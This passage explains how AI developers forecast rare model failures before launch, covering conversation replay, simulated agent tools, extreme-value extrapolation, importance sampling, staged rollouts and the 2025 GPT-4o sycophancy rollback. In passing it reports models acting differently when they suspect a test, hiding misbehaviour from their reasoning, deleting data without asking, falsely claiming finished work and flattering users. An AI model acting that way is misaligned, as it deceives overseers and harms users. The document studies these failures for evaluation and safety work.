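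The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes before a reply, for signs that it suspected a test.

| Sign in the chain of thought | Real conversations | Standard tests for misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| States that it is in a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasons about how people are grading or overseeing it | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

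On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. This is strong evidence that replays look more natural than standard tests. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment, whereas a new model has to continue an older model's and might detect that the earlier replies differ from what it would have written.

### Simulating an agent's tools

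Agents are harder to test this way because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read hundreds of files, run programs and send requests over a network. The company can rarely restore all of that to its state during the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the tools. When the agent under test issues a command, this second model writes a plausible result. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

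- It could see what happened in the original task, so it could return the same result when the agent issued the same command.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run commands on it.
- It could search a database of real commands and their results from other tasks.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

As a test of realism, GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to identify the real one. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

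Later results were a little worse. The judge picked the simulated version about 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had by then switched to a newer model as judge, which may be better at spotting simulations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports more evaluation awareness in simulated agent tasks than the researchers had found in chats. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. The 0.76% figure comes from a mix of models, so GPT-6 Astra may suspect tests more often in general. Reasoning about grading and oversight was almost equally common in simulated and real tasks, which suggests that the simulation was not the main cause.

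### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the rates of each behaviour with those in ChatGPT. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show more of a given behaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

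Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either, and the graders use it to detect deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Almost all the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one but not to plan for either. The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours involving tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. WildChat has few examples of such tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

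Conversations two or three years old can still help predict how a new model will behave, which is surprising given how much the mix of uses has changed. For ordinary chat, the differences between behaviours and between models seem large enough to show up even with an outdated mix. But WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so their conversations may be a better match for ChatGPT than for other assistants.

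Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had also appeared in an earlier comparison based on Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking misbehaviour, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may measure a model's general quality more than its potential for serious harm. GPT-5.4 may also favour replies that follow the policies of OpenAI, which made it. Nobody has checked these results against real failure rates at the other companies, which would have to measure those rates themselves.

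### Published forecasts

OpenAI has included forecasts from replayed conversations in several of its system cards. The first, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which means 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4, or 1.36 times the forecast if the two figures are comparable. Their revised forecast of 36.5, from a supposedly more realistic simulation, was further off.

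OpenAI described these forecasts as a pilot and used them mainly to look for signs that the new model had become much worse. The forecasts cover only what the model writes. ChatGPT has other safeguards that block some harmful replies, so users should see fewer violations than predicted.

The next forecasts show how hard it is to measure a forecast's accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 replies and warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. In July, the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000. Most of this 85% drop must have come from changes in how OpenAI made the estimates, because it found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the same method. OpenAI wrote that these changes also made it infeasible to score the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, and that it would make scoring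 a priority for future system cards.

The GPT-5.6 card contains more useful comparisons between the two models. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. It treated a difference as significant if the probability of its arising by chance was below 10%, and did not adjust for the number of behaviours tested. At that threshold, about one in ten unchanged behaviours would appear to have changed.

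The card also reports a median simulation error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI obtained these figures by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5, so they measure only how realistic the environment is. The forecasts' error will also depend on how people's requests change.

OpenAI has published separate forecasts for its staff's use of coding agents. It simulated GPT-5.6 Sol on internal tasks and predicted that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This is some evidence that the method works for agents, although some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the forecast was not based purely on its predecessor's use.

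OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. The graders flagged 34 of its attempts as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it might have arisen because a model behaved differently when it suspected a test. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed signs of suspecting one, and GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

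That check works only if the model states its suspicions. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The graders rely on the chain of thought, so some of the apparent improvement could come from their failing to recognise misbehaviour. They should still catch the most destructive actions, which are visible without it.

All these forecasts take the mix of uses from earlier conversations. OpenAI could also forecast the mix and publish the share of messages it expects each topic to have three months after a launch. It already releases monthly figures for ChatGPT, so anyone could check the forecast against them.

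## How can a small test speak for billions of messages?

Even a large test before launch covers only about a million conversations. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a failure that happens once in ten million replies would happen about 250 times a day, but it would probably not appear in the test. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own simulations.

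### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a deployer draws *n* messages at random from real traffic and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* clean replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, called the 95% upper bound, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

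*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

A clean test of a million messages is therefore consistent with up to three failures per million, or 7,500 a day at 2.5 billion daily messages. ChatGPT's traffic has probably grown well beyond that. It had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes an OpenAI executive's figure of 1.2 billion for November 2026. If each user sends as many messages as before, the total is about 4.3 billion a day, and the same test result is consistent with almost 13,000 daily failures. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the deployer of a product of any size would need a clean test as large as three days of its traffic.

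The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But the bound holds only if the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*.

An audit for unfamiliar failures needs a larger margin, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues had roughly 700,000 replies and set a threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. That is nearly seven times what 3 ÷ *n* would give, because they required ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

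### Asking the same query many times

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. A test that collects one reply per query usually records such a query as safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from Anthropic instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that any one reply to it is unwanted.

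Many harmful requests have a small chance of getting a harmful reply from a model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most probable reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

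A deployer who repeats the same queries learns more about the model, but not about its users. Asking 1,000 queries 100 times each produces 100,000 replies, yet only 1,000 samples of what people ask. By the formula from the previous section, a kind of request that is absent from 1,000 random queries could still make up as much as 0.3% of traffic, or 7.5 million messages a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume.

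### Extending a line beyond the test

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query, either by sampling many replies or by reading the probability of a particular reply directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p* and spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero.
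3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after launch, and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

The formula for the line follows from its definition. Let *S* be the share of queries that score above a value *ψ*. Among the highest scores, the method assumes that:

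*ln S = aψ + b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Now let *Q(n)* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds, so that *S* = 1 ÷ *n* at that score. Since ln(1 ÷ *n*) = −ln *n*, this gives −ln *n* = *aQ(n)* + *b*, and therefore:

*Q(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a*

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the same form for the forecast. The deployer converts a score *Q* back to a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

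Suppose the highest score in a test of 1,000 queries is −1.9 and the tenth-highest, which about one query in 100 reaches, is −2.2. A line through only these two points, used here for simplicity, has *a* ≈ −7.7 and *b* ≈ −21.5. The highest score then rises by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.2 | 0.01% |
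| 1,000 (from the test) | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.3 | 2.5% |

The worst of the 1,000 test queries fails about once in 800 attempts, so a test with one reply per query would almost certainly have missed the failure. Among 100,000 queries, the worst is forecast to fail about once in 40 attempts.

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It shows that the highest values in large samples from a wide range of distributions tend towards one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of *S* becomes a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern only by analogy with the regular way language models improve with training, so the evidence for it has to come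 from tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous technical information. The researchers made forecasts from small random subsets of these queries and compared them with the results from much larger subsets. They tested two Claude models and the versions of those models that had not yet been trained as assistants. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of its true elicitation probability.

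They also tried a simpler method, the log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses that curve to estimate the extremes. For safety, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Across all test sizes, the straight line gave too low a forecast for the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

Besides the risk from the worst query, the researchers forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure when every query gets a single reply. That chance can be high even if no query is very risky. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. The table shows the factor by which forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically off.

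| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 22 | 210 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but a minority were wrong by enormous factors, which raised the typical error to 22. In most of those cases, both the forecast and the true value were tiny, since the average error for the worst query was less than two percentage points.

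The log-normal fit does so badly on the share of queries above a threshold because the bell curve drops quickly at its edge. A small error in the highest scores therefore causes a huge error in the estimate of how many queries reach them.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted any reply that contained a key piece of the information. Forecasts for the worst query were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the actual value. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether that query's chance of eliciting the information would exceed 50%.

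The method has not been tested on a real launch. The deployments in the study were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, but going from 1,000 queries to 2.5 billion extends the line by a factor of 2.5 million. In the example above, extending the line that far gives the worst query an elicitation probability of about 37%, but if the real trend curves even slightly, the true figure could be very different. The line also depends on ten scores, so another random test of the same size could give a noticeably different forecast.

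### When the test lacks a kind of request

The forecast assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of requests in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false. They suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses as models improve.

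Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be far too low even when the distribution stays the same. Some of the error comes from which queries happen to be in the test, and this alone tends to make the forecast slightly too high. If the true pattern of scores is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. But if the test happens to miss a rare and risky kind of request that appears after launch, the forecast is likely to be too low.

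They tried the method on real messages labeled as toxic in WildChat, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

This record is much worse than the one in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where forecasts were more often too high. The queries may partly explain the difference. Jones and colleagues had one model generate all the requests on a topic from the same instructions, so the requests were probably more alike than messages from thousands of people. A deployer's real traffic is closer to WildChat in this respect.

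New uses cause a more serious problem, because even a larger sample of old messages would not include them. Suppose a deployer tests a million past messages, finds no failures, and concludes that the failure rate is at most three per million. It then releases a feature that attracts a new kind of request. These requests make up 1% of messages, and one in 1,000 of them fails. They alone add ten failures per million messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 25,000 failures a day, more than three times the supposed maximum. The extrapolated line has the same problem, because all ten scores behind it came from old uses.

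Shifts of this size do happen, as the growth in image requests to ChatGPT showed. After OpenAI released another image model in April 2026, images and other media made up more than 10% of messages in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also reports that people had tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as when they started.

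Schwarzer and Niekum measured how a mismatch between test and deployment affects forecasts in a game where a model must keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt to extract the password and the deployment contained the other kinds, the average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough. So a deployer cannot assume that a forecast based on last year's messages will hold this year just because the messages look similar.

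Conversations changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with a fairly modest effect, which suggests the assumption may be good enough for common failures. A deployer that expects a new use can collect or write queries for it and make a separate forecast, but it still has to guess how common that use will be.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Extrapolation estimates failures that the test did not contain. A deployer can instead choose a test that contains more of these failures, then correct the estimate for their overrepresentation. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their simulation.

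Suppose a cheap classifier flags 1% of past conversations as risky, and the deployer can afford to replay 20,000. A random sample would include about 200 flagged conversations. If the model fails in 0.5% of those, the deployer should expect one failure, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. It decides to replay 10,000 flagged conversations and 10,000 others, with these results:

| Conversations | Share of traffic | Replayed | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
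|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1% | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| All others | 99% | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 20,000 | 50 | | 0.005% |

The raw failure rate in this test is 50 out of 20,000, or 0.25%. This is 50 times too high because flagged conversations make up half the test but only 1% of traffic. Weighting each group by its real share of traffic gives the correct estimate of 0.005%. The estimate for flagged conversations is also much steadier when based on 50 failures than on one.

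For the other conversations, 10,000 clean replies still allow a failure rate of up to 0.03%, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule. Since these conversations are 99% of traffic, they could contain six times as many failures as the flagged ones. Oversampling therefore gives a precise count of the failures the classifier is designed to detect, but a weaker check on everything else.

Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to the replies to a single query, a technique called importance sampling. They make a copy of the model more likely to misbehave by adjusting its internal activity while it writes. They then sample replies from the copy and multiply each harmful one by a weight:

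*weight = probability of the reply from the original model ÷ its probability from the altered copy*

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply 0.01% of the time and the copy gives one 10% of the time. Each harmful reply from the copy then gets a weight of 0.01% ÷ 10%, or 0.001. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 0.01%. If the 500 replies came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

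In their tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, which greatly reduces the sampling needed for the first step of Jones and colleagues' forecast. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of ChatGPT or Claude do not have. It can also miss a type of harmful reply that the altered copy rarely writes.

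They also found that rewording a request without trying to get around the safeguards could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. A test that uses only one version of each request may therefore poorly predict how the model will respond to people who word the same request differently.

Another approach reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe behaviour, and search for similar prompts that produce worse. If each round keeps the worst 10%, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 replies to estimate how often models would write excessively long answers. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their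 internals.

A program assembled the prompts in that study from text fragments, so they were not messages from people. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often something will happen in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes feeding its precise estimates into Jones and colleagues' forecast. But its method measures how often random inputs lead to a particular next word, so someone would first have to adapt it to measure how often a single query leads to a harmful reply.

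Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test, which is a reason to prefer extrapolation. To make extrapolation more accurate, they train the model so that its riskiest responses follow the line more closely, and they penalise or block changes that would make it riskier. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. On the toxic WildChat messages, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the factor was 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little less than half.

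So far they have done this only with models much smaller than those behind the main assistants. Because the score depended only on the first word of the reply, a model could also learn to score better without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of one model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies and the retrained version in none.

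## What does a staged rollout reveal, and what does it miss?

A staged rollout gives the new version to a small number of real users first, so it can reveal requests that no test before launch could include because people had not yet thought of making them. How much the deployer learns depends on who those users are and what the deployer measures during the rollout.

### From GPT-2 to private betas

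OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued any text it was given. The company published four versions between February and November, each larger than the last. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the time between releases let OpenAI analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. When OpenAI released the third version in August, it wrote that a research partner's findings or malicious use of that version could still change its plan to publish the largest.

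While OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, it learned mostly about the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The fourth and largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the third and 6.07 for the second. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to go ahead with the release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI still released the largest version.

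OpenAI learned much less about what people did with GPT-2. Anyone could download the model and run it privately, so the company had no usage logs. It found no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It noticed people discussing whether GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, and it later had to stop people from using GPT-3 for spam, among other misuse. Public projects also provided some evidence of legitimate demand. In the summer of 2019, DeepTabNine used GPT-2 to complete programmers' code, years before coding became a leading use of assistants.

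The delay gave OpenAI limited control. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. A leak can also end a stage early. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the model itself leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

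OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, where it could see requests and withdraw access, and first opened it to a small group of users in a private beta. OpenAI ended its waiting list only once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

### How a percentage rollout works

When a company updates a product that people already use, it can give the new version to a random percentage of them. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe how the ride-hailing company Uber does this:

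1. A program assigns users at random to a treatment group, which gets the new version, or a control group of the same size, which keeps the old one. Everyone else also keeps the old version, but their data doesn't count.
2. The system continuously compares the two groups on a few important measures, such as how often the app crashes or how many sessions end in an order.
3. If the new version does significantly worse, the system alerts the developers. They or the system can then revert the change, which means switching everyone back to the old version.
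4. If no problem appears, the system enlarges the treatment group.

Uber's example takes five days:

| Share of users | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Control group | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Old version, not counted | 98% | 90% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Continuous checking makes false alarms more likely. An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, and a company that repeats it every hour for a week has 168 chances of one. Uber therefore uses a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each check and so keeps the chance of any false alarm during the week below 5%.

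The early stages mainly limit damage, because small groups give imprecise results. If a share *q* of users gets the new version and everyone else serves as the control group, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1 ÷ [*q*(1 − *q*)], so it is about five times as large at 5% as at 50%. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, found that experiments at LinkedIn went through four stages of about six days each on average. They recommend moving through the small stages as soon as the risk looks low, then staying at 50% for at least a week, because a one-day test mostly measures heavy users.

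A cautious rollout can do more damage than a fast one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Releasing it to 10% of users for two weeks loses more money than releasing it to 50% for two days, but only the larger release would detect the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI took about a day to roll out the update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and of what ChatGPT remembered about users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check.

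The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but they had no launch test that measured it. The company's research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, were not yet part of its launch checks.

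OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the testers' unease, and it decided to launch. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, gave a less flattering account. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

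The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce this behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

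ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A rollout that reaches all of them by its second day leaves almost no time to learn from the first stage. OpenAI was relying on the earlier A/B test instead, but its account doesn't give the test's size or length.

OpenAI calls its expert testing "vibe checks". In this case, the testers' vague impression was a better guide than the measurements, though Willison (2025) cites the term as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes".

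### Why users' approval hid the fault

A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply when they read it. A person who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brave, and learn only months later that it was a mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's A/B test also shared a weakness with the update's training, because both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. If a model has learned to win approval by flattery, its approval rating cannot reveal the problem. The assistants that trained with a simulated user and then scored well with the same simulator had a similar problem.

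Averages can also hide sycophancy because it is much more common in some conversations than in others. In a 2026 Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two subjects Anthropic described as exceptions. An overall score gives these subjects little weight if most people are asking about spreadsheets and recipes.

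OpenAI called the unexpected growth in personal advice one of the biggest lessons of the episode, and promised to make this use a larger part of its safety work. It had therefore misjudged both how common the use would be and how often the model would fail at it, and these errors multiply. If personal advice becomes five times as common and the model fails twice as often at it, users get ten times as many bad replies.

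Years earlier, search companies had found that usage and revenue can rise when a product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Bing show very poor results to some users. Those users had to search again and clicked on more advertisements, so searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%.

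Kohavi and colleagues recommend judging a search engine by how often people return, since satisfied users come back. That is sensible for a search engine but risky for an assistant that people confide in, because someone becoming dependent on it also comes back more often. A sycophantic model could therefore look like an improvement.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised several changes in May 2025. Its record since then is mixed:

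| Promise | Evidence since May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before each launch | OpenAI did this for GPT-5 |
| Block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests look good | Outsiders cannot easily check, because a blocked launch may never become public |
| Consider an "alpha" phase for volunteers before some launches | The GPT-5 system card does not mention one |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | OpenAI has published more test results, but removed GPT-4o in August without warning |

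OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). The company also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, a measurement it lacked in April. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI still had no established benchmark for emotional dependence when it launched GPT-5. It added one that autumn, along with a test of replies to people showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results for ChatGPT's default model before and after an update on 3 October:

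| Replies that followed OpenAI's rules | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, so the August model did not fail this often in ordinary use. But the company had again launched a model without a test for an important behaviour. It had added a test for the behaviour that had just caused it trouble, but left a closely related one untested for two more months.

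### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose the old version behaves badly in 1 conversation per 10,000 and the new one in 2. The number of conversations needed in each arm of an A/B test, meaning with each version, is approximately:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise, called the power, at 80%. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, the result is 7.84 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001², or about 235,000.

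With that many conversations in each arm, the deployer should expect about 24 failures with the old version and 47 with the new one. With only 10,000, it should expect one and two, a difference that could easily be chance. The required number depends heavily on how common the behaviour is and how much it changes:

| Rise in the failure rate | Conversations needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 15% | 680 |
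| From 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
| From 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 | 784,000 |
| From 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 2.35 million |

A large deployer can collect this many quickly. In mid-2025, 1% of ChatGPT's traffic was about 25 million messages a day. At the price Tamkin and colleagues reported for Clio, having a language model read 470,000 conversations would cost about $230. So a lack of data probably isn't why OpenAI's A/B test missed the sycophancy. If sycophancy was as common in advice as Anthropic later found, a few thousand of those conversations could have revealed a large increase, but OpenAI had no grader for sycophancy.

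A small deployer with 10,000 conversations a day has more trouble. If it compares 5% of its users with another 5%, each group has 500 conversations a day, and detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 takes 470 days. Splitting all its users equally shortens this to 47 days but exposes half of them to the new version.

Mistakes by the grader further raise the number of conversations needed. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 11 conversations per 10,000 with the old version and 12 with the new one. Detecting that difference takes about 1.8 million conversations in each arm, nearly eight times as many as with a perfect grader.

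The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. If one person has the same kind of conversation every night, the extra ones add little information, so the deployer needs more conversations in total. Testing many behaviours at once also takes more data, because the deployer has to set a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

### Effects that fade and harms that build up

A/B tests usually last days or weeks, and the effect of a new version can change after that. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a novelty effect, which fades as people get used to something new, from a primacy effect, which grows as they adopt it.

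In one example, Microsoft changed a button on the msn.com home page so that it opened the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Microsoft concluded that people had kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before, and stopped the experiment.

Novelty effects are easy to overlook. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a program that looks for a steady trend in a new feature's measured effect as people use the feature more. Most of the experimenters whose tests it flagged had not realised they had a novelty effect. Big changes were among the most likely to cause one, because people explore them in the first few days. A new model for an assistant can be a big change, so people may experiment with it a lot in the first week but soon stop.

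Harm that builds up slowly is harder to detect because early results show little of it. At Google, for example, showing more advertisements can raise revenue at first, but people who see too many poor ones learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured this effect by running A/B tests for about three months and then giving both groups the same version. Any remaining difference had to come from changes in people's habits during the test.

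To get results before the test ended, Google also gave the test version to a new random group each day and compared that group with people who had used it for weeks. The effects on phones were so strong that Google cut the number of advertisements there by about half over two years.

A deployer could use the same design to test whether a model makes people dependent on it. It would randomly assign people to two groups, give each group a different model for three months, then switch both to the same model and compare how often each group turned to it for comfort or decisions. But if one of the original models does make people dependent, its group could be harmed for three months, so the deployer would need rules for stopping early.

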